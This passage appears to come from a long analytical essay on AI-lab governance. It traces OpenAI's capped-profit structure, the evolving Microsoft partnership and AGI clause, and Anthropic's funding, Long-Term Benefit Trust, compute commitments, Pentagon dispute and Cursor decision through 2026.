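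OpenAI called the new venture a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. This limit would not matter for most start-ups, because hardly any investment returns that much, but OpenAI expected AGI to be worth many times the cap. It wanted to offer investors the profits of a very successful technology company and keep any much larger sums for humanity.

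The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and OpenAI adopted rules to keep investors from capturing the board. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees also had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter came before their returns, and a large purple box at the start of the paperwork warned them of this.

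In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop OpenAI from restructuring for profit again after doing it once, and how anyone could know that the cap on investors' returns would not rise from 100 times their investment to 1,000.

At first the caps became tighter. The limit of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round, as the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains, and OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. In 2021 Altman said that the cap was in "single digits now". A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the total investment of $13 billion. GeekWire reported that Musk's lawyer walked Nadella through this memo at the 2026 trial. According to a footnote, the figure would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in about four years and pass 100 times Microsoft's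 investment in about fifteen.

In October 2025 the two companies removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, and the restructuring left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27%. Suppose AGI one day lets OpenAI pay its owners $1 trillion. The terms in the 2023 memo would have capped Microsoft's payout at $92 billion, or about twice that after four years of increases. If Microsoft still held 27%, it would receive $270 billion, and its payout would keep growing with the total. The original design would have sent everything above the investors' caps to the nonprofit.

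Irpan's worry was therefore justified, but OpenAI had never promised to keep the structure for ever. It wrote in 2019 that it might change the details "as the world changes". Nadella testified that Microsoft had invested on the understanding that OpenAI would keep changing its business model to meet the high costs of AI (Kumar, 2026, *Musk Versus OpenAI*).

### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion four months after OpenAI created its capped-profit company. In 2016 Microsoft had offered cheap computing in return for publicity, and now it wanted a share of the results. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two agreed to develop new supercomputing technology together on Azure. Microsoft (2019) said they would "accelerate breakthroughs in AI". Kahn (2019) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out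 of Corporate Hands* that some of the money might return to Microsoft as OpenAI paid for Azure.

OpenAI presented the deal as a way to avoid becoming an ordinary business. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most obvious way to pay for computers was to build a product, but that doing so would mean "changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Karpathy had also warned that products would distract from research when he suggested that Tesla fund OpenAI's work.

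Microsoft did not get ordinary control of OpenAI in return. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a significant but not a majority stake. Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. Brockman saw no conflict between the deal and OpenAI's founding ideals, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if licensing went against its mission. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, was more critical and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

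The partnership soon went beyond these terms. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI also gave up its plan to avoid products. In 2019 it had hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to make money, but by the end of 2022 it had released ChatGPT.

Brockman's safeguard did not last either. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had the right to use OpenAI's models and infrastructure through 2030. OpenAI apparently could no longer decide case by case what to license, if it had ever been free to do so.

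In the same announcement, Microsoft wrote that it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build more computing capacity, mainly for research and training. A minority shareholder does not normally decide whether a company may build its own data centres, but Microsoft could because OpenAI had promised to rely on its cloud.

### Who could declare AGI

OpenAI's best answer to anyone who thought it had sold out was that Microsoft could profit only from pre-AGI technology, while AGI itself would stay with a company controlled by a nonprofit. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording of this promise changed.

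The Charter's definition of AGI was a poor basis for a contract because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as "most economically valuable work" and how autonomous a system has to be. OpenAI did not say in its 2019 announcement who would settle such a disagreement. Presumably the decision belonged to OpenAI, and ultimately to the nonprofit's board, since OpenAI and Microsoft added outside verification only in 2025.

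On paper this gave the board a great deal of power, because it could end Microsoft's licence by deciding that AGI had arrived. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI hands its wailing investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to benefiting humanity.

In practice, the board would have struggled to use its power to declare AGI. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, so it would have needed somewhere else to run its AGI after cutting Microsoft off. Microsoft would surely have disputed the declaration, and it might have kept the last model from before the declaration, which could have been nearly as capable. The board would also have had mixed motives, because declaring AGI early would have freed OpenAI from an expensive contract, but any declaration would have risked a break with its main supplier.

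In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete test for AGI. Documents described by The Information in December 2024 defined it as systems able to generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. This made it harder for OpenAI to get out of the contract by declaring AGI early, but someone would still have had to judge how much a system could earn.

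The test also changed the purpose of the clause. Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI was able to earn everything it owed its early investors, much as a lender's claim ends when a loan is repaid. A dangerously capable AI that made little money would not have met the test. OpenAI was also far from such profits. Microsoft's accounts suggested that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in the three months to September 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

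In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI still had to make the declaration first. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) did not explain who would choose the experts or describe any way for Microsoft or the panel to act if OpenAI made no declaration. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but it would have done little to help the public learn whether OpenAI had AGI but had not declared it.

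The same agreement made the panel's verdict much less important. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would have expired in 2030 anyway.

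The exception was models that OpenAI meant only for internal use. The agreement classed these as research, so Microsoft would have lost its rights to them once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI could have kept an AGI from Microsoft by never selling it. This matters because a developer might well use its first AGI privately to speed up its own research. But if OpenAI had released an AGI as a product, the clause would no longer have kept it from Microsoft.

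In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The April announcement did not mention the expert panel or the research rights, so parts of the older arrangement may remain in the contract. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, so it will be able to use AGI if OpenAI releases it before then.

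Ending the clause had some merit, because for years billions of dollars had depended on whether and when OpenAI announced AGI, which gave both companies a financial reason to argue for whichever answer suited them. But the promise to keep AGI from Microsoft had also been part of OpenAI's case for taking an incumbent's money, and OpenAI did not replace it with another way to do so.

### The end of exclusivity

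Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in stages, as its published terms show.

| Agreement | OpenAI's cloud services | Microsoft's licence | Revenue sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft is the exclusive provider | Preferred partner for selling pre-AGI technology | No terms published |
| January 2025 | Microsoft may supply new capacity before anyone else; OpenAI's API stays on Azure | Models and infrastructure, through 2030 | Each company pays the other |
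| October 2025 | Microsoft loses first claim on new capacity; the API stays on Azure until AGI | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032 | Continues until the panel verifies AGI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all products through any cloud, but usually releases them first on Azure | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a limit; Microsoft pays nothing |

The last important piece of Microsoft's exclusivity was OpenAI's API (application programming interface), the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. As long as the API ran only on Azure, a business that bought its computing from Amazon had to deal with Microsoft to use the models this way.

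Microsoft received financial concessions in return for these rights. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue but continued to receive a share of OpenAI's. According to GeekWire, The Information reported that OpenAI's remaining payments were capped at $38 billion.

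On 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI published revised terms for their partnership, with a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and capped payments through 2030. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described the same terms on 28 July. Neither company appears to have announced a new agreement that month, so the article was probably a late account of the April one.

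By then, OpenAI was already using its freedom to work with other large companies. Amazon had finished paying for its $50 billion investment and owned roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report of 31 July cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Google was also a supplier, as Foley noted, although Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI to build AGI before Google did.

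OpenAI has several suppliers, so it depends less on any one of them, and Microsoft can no longer stop it from building or renting computers elsewhere. OpenAI still depends on incumbents as a group. At the end of June 2026, it owed Microsoft $6.0 billion for business already done, according to *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI But Keeps Profit Margins Hidden From Investors* (Prior, 2026).

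### Microsoft's fear of becoming IBM

Microsoft also feared depending on OpenAI. In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM bought the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, then a small company, and let Microsoft sell it to other manufacturers. Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

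Nadella said at the trial that the investment was risky because Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. It was therefore a "one-way door" that took scarce computers away from Microsoft's own AI teams. Microsoft was outsourcing much of its most important development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so he wanted it to have rights to whatever OpenAI invented and to keep building its own knowledge. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* describes the investment as a survival bet rather than a commitment to the nonprofit's mission.

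Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its business with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) estimated Microsoft's AI revenue for that year at about $34 billion, which would put OpenAI's share at around 70%. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) gave the same share. The percentage is approximate because Microsoft had not published its AI revenue for the full year. In the following quarter, OpenAI brought in $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026).

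Some of this is Microsoft's own money coming back, since Microsoft invests in OpenAI and OpenAI spends on Azure. But Microsoft had invested only $11.9 billion by June 2026, about half of what it took in from OpenAI in that year alone.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, contains a warning much like the one in Anthropic's prospectus. Microsoft's AI strategy depends partly on outside companies, and "many of these partners compete with us". The report adds that Microsoft has limited ability to control or influence these partners, and that it may change how it divides its computing capacity among customers.

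Since 2025 Microsoft has reduced its dependence on OpenAI mainly by building its own models. The agreement of October 2025 allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and the wording implies that its contract with OpenAI had previously restricted it from doing so. The agreement also limits how much compute Microsoft's models may use if it builds AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI has been declared, but OpenAI said the limits were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

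Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had pressed for an ethics board there, runs this effort as head of Microsoft's AI division. He said Microsoft had been "sort of set free" by the October contract (Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*). In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own. Suleyman wants the company to become one of the top four AI laboratories, alongside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought that superintelligence would be the most valuable technology of all time, and that Microsoft therefore could not depend on another company for it indefinitely.

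Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, and it uses Claude in parts of Copilot, its AI assistant. The April agreement made Microsoft's position more like IBM's in one respect, because OpenAI could now license the same technology to anyone. Unlike IBM, Microsoft owned more than a quarter of its supplier and was developing a substitute for OpenAI's technology.

### A competitor to Google and a second incumbent

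The partnership created a serious competitor to Google. OpenAI needed far more computing than donors could pay for, and Microsoft supplied it early, when the outcome was very uncertain. Nadella testified that no one else had been willing to fund OpenAI and that Microsoft could have lost everything. He had an interest in saying so, and OpenAI had found other investors by March 2019, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. But neither could have provided what a cloud company could. The main alternatives to Microsoft would have been Amazon and Google, and taking Google's money would have defeated the purpose of creating a competitor to it.

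The partnership also made Microsoft, an incumbent, much stronger. Gains on its OpenAI investment added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's reported net income in the last quarter of 2025. Microsoft now has a licence to everything OpenAI sells and experience of running OpenAI's models at enormous scale, and it is free to use both while it builds a rival. It already had money and a respected research division before 2019, as Recht pointed out to Kahn, so it might have become a strong competitor on its own. Nadella's testimony about the "massive dependency" suggests that he did not want to rely on Microsoft managing this alone.

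Until 2025 Microsoft put most of its effort behind OpenAI, so there was roughly one contender in the race to build AGI where there might have been two. The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI itself, which meant the partnership had helped to produce a second contender. If extra competitors make a race more dangerous, the agreement was a step in the wrong direction, even though it gave OpenAI more independence.

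For those who worry more about concentrated power, the result is better than a world in which only Google had advanced AI, but by less than the number of companies suggests. Musk asked the jury whether they really wanted "Microsoft controlling digital superintelligence". Microsoft does not control OpenAI and has lost much of its contractual influence. But it has the right to use whatever models OpenAI releases through 2032, so if OpenAI reaches AGI first and sells it, Microsoft, one of the world's largest technology companies, will have it too.

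Nadella told the jury that the partnership had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world. Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, nor of any grants it had made or research it had produced. By then, the public had benefited from the partnership mainly through products that OpenAI and Microsoft sell, such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

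## Anthropic as a competitor funded by large companies, 2021 to 2026

Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI when Microsoft became its partner, and he led the work on GPT-3, which Microsoft licensed in 2020. He left at the end of that year and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in early 2021. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had not left because of the Microsoft deal, though many people had assumed so. He said he had not objected to selling AI either, since he had helped to do it.

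Amodei's own explanation was that the founders wanted a cautious and honest way of building powerful AI, and did not think they could get it by persuading OpenAI's leaders. He told Fridman that it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision", so people with a different vision should go and carry it out. DeepMind's founders had spent seven years arguing with Google, which lends his view some support, but each person who follows his advice adds a competitor to the race.

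He had told Fortune in 2023 that the founders shared two beliefs: that models would keep improving as developers gave them more compute, and that more compute would not give a model good values, so developers also had to work on safety. The first belief made it almost certain that Anthropic would need money from a large, established company.

### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic explained its reasoning in a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to study those models. A company that builds them can also tell governments what is feasible. It can also start a race to the top, which Amodei described to Fridman as pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example.

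The research argument is the easiest to accept, but it only shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models. They could get that access by working for Google or by persuading developers to give it to outsiders. Anthropic's founders would answer that a model's owner decides what outsiders may study and what happens when the results are inconvenient.

All this assumes that somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. Altman made the same assumption in 2015, when he told Musk that someone other than Google should build it first. Anthropic's founders helped carry out his plan, then applied his argument to OpenAI.

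### The first investors

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021, which raised $124 million. He had the same motive as when he invested in DeepMind. Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and main donor to the foundation Open Philanthropy, also invested. Altman had once proposed him for OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy had bought a seat on that board in 2017.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's money, and gave to projects meant to prevent catastrophes. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that Bankman-Fried had cared about AI safety, but that Anthropic had seen enough warning signs to give him only non-voting shares and keep him off the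 board.

This was lucky, because FTX collapsed that November and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that FTX's bankruptcy estate held roughly 8% of Anthropic, and that institutional investors bought the stake in 2024 for $884 million. The estate had to raise money for FTX's creditors, so it had no reason to prefer buyers who worried about AI, even if the original investor had.

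The two rounds totaled about $700 million, roughly 0.5% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026. Like Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, this money soon stopped mattering, but by then Anthropic had created a mechanism to keep later investors from taking over.

### Whether rivals followed Anthropic's example

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of written safety frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stronger safeguards if its models developed particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a framework based on a similar idea three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework.

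The order of events fits Amodei's theory, but it also fits other explanations. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and an independent group of evaluators had been urging companies to adopt such policies. Pressure from either could have led companies to write their frameworks without Anthropic. I don't think the evidence settles the question, but Anthropic's working example probably helped governments ask for these policies and made it harder for rivals to refuse.

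A framework is also easy to copy as long as it does not force anyone to stop. After rivals had copied Anthropic's framework, the company gave up the most demanding promise in it. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reported that by March 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back a model merely because it did not know how to make it safe. She attributed this to competition and noted that OpenAI had also loosened its policies.

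### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. According to Mallaby, it rushed the release because of a false rumour about Anthropic's plans.

Anthropic did hold back, and as a result it lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. But even a careful competitor can speed up a race simply by existing. Anthropic's restraint did not slow anyone down, because OpenAI was reacting to what it thought Anthropic might do.

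The restraint did not last long either. In early 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch, according to a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it said outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4. Moskovitz said around then that he had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with its launches. Anthropic had never published such a promise, so it is hard to say whether it broke one or whether its backers inferred one because they wanted it.

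In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company had once held Claude back to avoid accelerating progress.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of what Anthropic would have to achieve to make up for this. A fourth or fifth company raises the chance of catastrophe by about 6 percentage points, while a fivefold increase in every company's safety work lowers it by about 21. If one effect can be subtracted from the other, a new developer could more than offset the risk it added by getting every company to make even half of that increase. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has caused its rivals to spend more on safety, and published frameworks are poor evidence of spending.

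### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because they wanted money from people who might not share their aims. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who would select a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board.

The trust holds a single Class T share, which earns no money, never expires, and lets the trust elect and remove most of the directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the company's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it and replace directors if the board ignored them, but they could not stop the release themselves.

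Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The post also describes the board as it stood on 7 October 2026, shortly before the listing. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Jay Kreps to its four seats, but Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him.

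When all four seats were filled, the trust's directors could outvote the others four to three. The vacancy meant the board could split three to three, and Dario Amodei, who breaks ties as chief executive, would have won any vote that divided the trust's directors from the rest. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the trust's directors seem to have held a majority for about a month before losing it. The trustees could have restored it at any time. Most likely they saw no quarrel coming, though people who expected to use their power would probably have acted sooner.

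The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. In October the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Lichtenberg reported that the fifth seat was empty. None of the four is known for research on AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was known for it, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

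### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed large enough majorities of shareholders to change it without the trustees' consent. The majorities required would rise as the trust gained power. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. For example, the trust would have offered little protection against Amazon and Google if they had held enough votes to help abolish it.

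By October 2026 outsiders could see somewhat more about the trust, but the most important part, the trust's own agreement, was still unpublished. The company's charter gives shareholders no way to override the trust, as loops explains, and the trust must agree before anyone can convert its special share into an ordinary one. Any power to dissolve the trust must therefore lie in the unpublished agreement. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) adds that the company and groups of long-standing large shareholders can go to court to enforce the agreement, but it does not list the public, whose interests the trust is supposed to protect.

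The listing made the founders, rather than outside investors, the main threat to the trust. The founders' joint share also elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so four of them are enough, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot agree, the share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

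Anthropic also created a class of shares that gives its employees a vote on a few limited matters, which is why Mowshowitz thinks the founders can overrule the trust only with the staff's support. Employees are harder to satisfy than most shareholders, but they own a good deal of Anthropic and could lose a lot of money if it decided to slow down. OpenAI's founders had also told Musk in 2017 that individuals' power to leave would not be enough to restrain whoever controlled a company close to AGI.

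The arrangement looks strong against a takeover by an incumbent. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, interviewed by Ortutay (2026) for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, compared it with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk had offered so much that Twitter's directors could have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors have more room to refuse, and Anthropic's directors also have the backing of the founders' votes. DeepMind's founders had no comparable protection after 2014.

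Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The directors decide how to measure that benefit, so they could fail the test without breaking any rule.

### What the suppliers own and what Anthropic owes them

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic since 2023. In November 2025, Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion. None of the four elected a director to the October board. The stakes below for Amazon and Google are the post-offering projections in Anthropic's filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). On the day of the listing they were slightly lower, at 14.6% and 13.4%. The commitment figures below come from Anthropic's filings, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing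 locks in $276B for three clouds* and Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Company | Equity | Votes | Anthropic's commitment to buy compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.7% (projected) | Generally none | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Amazon | 14.7% (projected) | Generally none | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Microsoft | An investor; size of stake not disclosed | Not disclosed | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 |
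| Nvidia | Promised up to $10 billion in 2025 | Not disclosed | Supplies chips, including those in SpaceX's data centres |
| SpaceX | No reported stake | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029, with an early exit |

The first three commitments come to $276.2 billion. All of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases add up to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's specialised chips between 2028 and 2031, and does not count this in the $895.4 billion.

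Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own limit. Amazon's stake is above 12%, so either Amazon waived the limit or the agreement measures ownership differently. Either way, the cap is not a reliable restraint on Amazon, and Amazon's lack of votes is a stronger protection.

Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in installments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for using compute. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue, and can defer payment if revenue falls short. Google's total would fall by up to $10 billion if it buys shares alongside the public offering, and EconoTimes describes an agreement for Google to buy about $10 billion of shares.

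These conditions reward growth, although they are ordinary business terms and Anthropic told investors that it had usually exceeded the revenue targets. If the board delayed a model for a year to make it safer and revenue fell below target, Google could hold back money when Anthropic most needed it, without casting a vote or expressing any view about safety.

### Whether several suppliers are safer than one

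OpenAI's early dependence on Microsoft shows the problem with relying on a single large partner. Anthropic is in a better position because it has several. If Amazon became difficult to work with, Anthropic could run at least some of its work on Google's or SpaceX's chips, and customers could still buy Claude through Microsoft.

The suppliers also need Anthropic. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of all the cloud business that customers had promised Amazon by the end of September. Amazon therefore has a strong reason not to drive Anthropic away, particularly to Google.

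Having three suppliers does not give Anthropic much bargaining power, however, because it has given up most of its ability to leave them. It must pay the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract or, with Microsoft, for capacity that never arrives. Spread evenly over the contracts, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, around half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

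Shorter contracts would leave Anthropic freer, but they cost it significantly more than long-term ones. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. Rijo reports that this spending was a main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million.

Anthropic can afford these bills for now. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, and its listing raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). That would make it less dependent on the cloud companies, though it would still have to buy chips from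 other companies.

Sales are harder to diversify than suppliers. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through the cloud companies' marketplaces rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, then fell to 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic therefore became much more dependent on the incumbents' customers while it was adding suppliers, and that dependence has only recently stopped growing.

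Judging by these contracts, I think having several suppliers protects Anthropic well against any one of them but poorly against pressures that affect them all.

### The Pentagon's demands

The US government applied that kind of pressure in February 2026. Anthropic already supplied Claude to the military but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label designed for companies that might endanger military systems.

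Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all do business with the military. If the government had been able to enforce this, Anthropic could have lost nearly all its compute at once, despite having four suppliers. The sanctions that followed were narrower, and the cloud companies kept selling Claude to other customers.

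OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's declaration. Altman said that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But the agreement allowed all lawful uses and relied heavily on existing law to define the limits, the approach Anthropic had rejected. After public criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. The Information reported that Google later agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful government purpose.

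In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater". Goldman took the quarrel as a sign of how little the two companies could be expected to cooperate on safety. Anthropic's position was also somewhat ironic, because the military was reportedly conducting operations in Iran at the time with a targeting system that incorporated Claude. Anthropic objected to two particular uses and had no general objection to war.

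The episode counts against the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic set an example at considerable risk to itself, and its rivals took the business. The Pentagon could insist on its terms because it could choose among several capable developers, much as Anthropic benefits from being able to choose among several cloud companies. A single dominant developer might have resisted for longer if it had wanted to. Google had once promised DeepMind's founders that nobody would use their technology for military purposes, but it is far from certain that a dominant Google would have resisted.

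However, OpenAI strengthened its wording only after Anthropic's refusal had made surveillance a public issue. Customers also stayed with Anthropic, whose annualised revenue passed $19 billion in early March, up 36% in two weeks, according to Goldman. Anthropic could afford to stand by its principles because the Pentagon was a small customer, and it might have found it much harder to refuse Amazon.

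*Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* recounts that Hegseth imposed sanctions under two supply-chain laws and that Anthropic challenged both in court in March. A federal judge in San Francisco suspended one of the sanctions later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other while it considered the case. Relations with the rest of the government had improved by 29 September, when Amodei stood with President Trump and other AI executives outside the White House after a meeting on AI. Anthropic's rivals have kept their military agreements.

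### OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor

Cursor makes a popular programming tool that runs on other companies' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. Until then Cursor would keep the models it had but get no new ones.

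OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives trust as the reason for cutting Cursor off. After Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken its contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also wanted to be sure that customers would use its next model, Astra, within its rules. These are reasonable concerns, and the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner. But OpenAI sells a rival programming tool and Musk had been suing it for two years, so it would have had reasons to cut Cursor off even if Musk's companies had kept their contracts.

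Anthropic did the opposite and expanded its supply of Claude to Cursor. The year before, it had acted much more like OpenAI. It sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI was buying the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said then that it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Selling Claude to a company owned by Musk is odd in the same way, because he has his own frontier developer.

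Anthropic depends on SpaceX for compute. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, compared with the $1.25 billion reported earlier. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could then avoid paying most of the $120.5 billion if it finds a better option, but Musk could also take away a large part of its compute.

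This does not prove that Anthropic kept supplying Cursor to please Musk. Cursor's users were valuable customers, and OpenAI's departure was a chance to win more of them, so a company with no ties to SpaceX might well have made the same choice. But cutting Cursor off as OpenAI did would have offended SpaceX, a supplier that would soon be free to leave. SpaceX has this leverage even though it owns no shares in Anthropic and has no seat on its board.

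## The fight for control of OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

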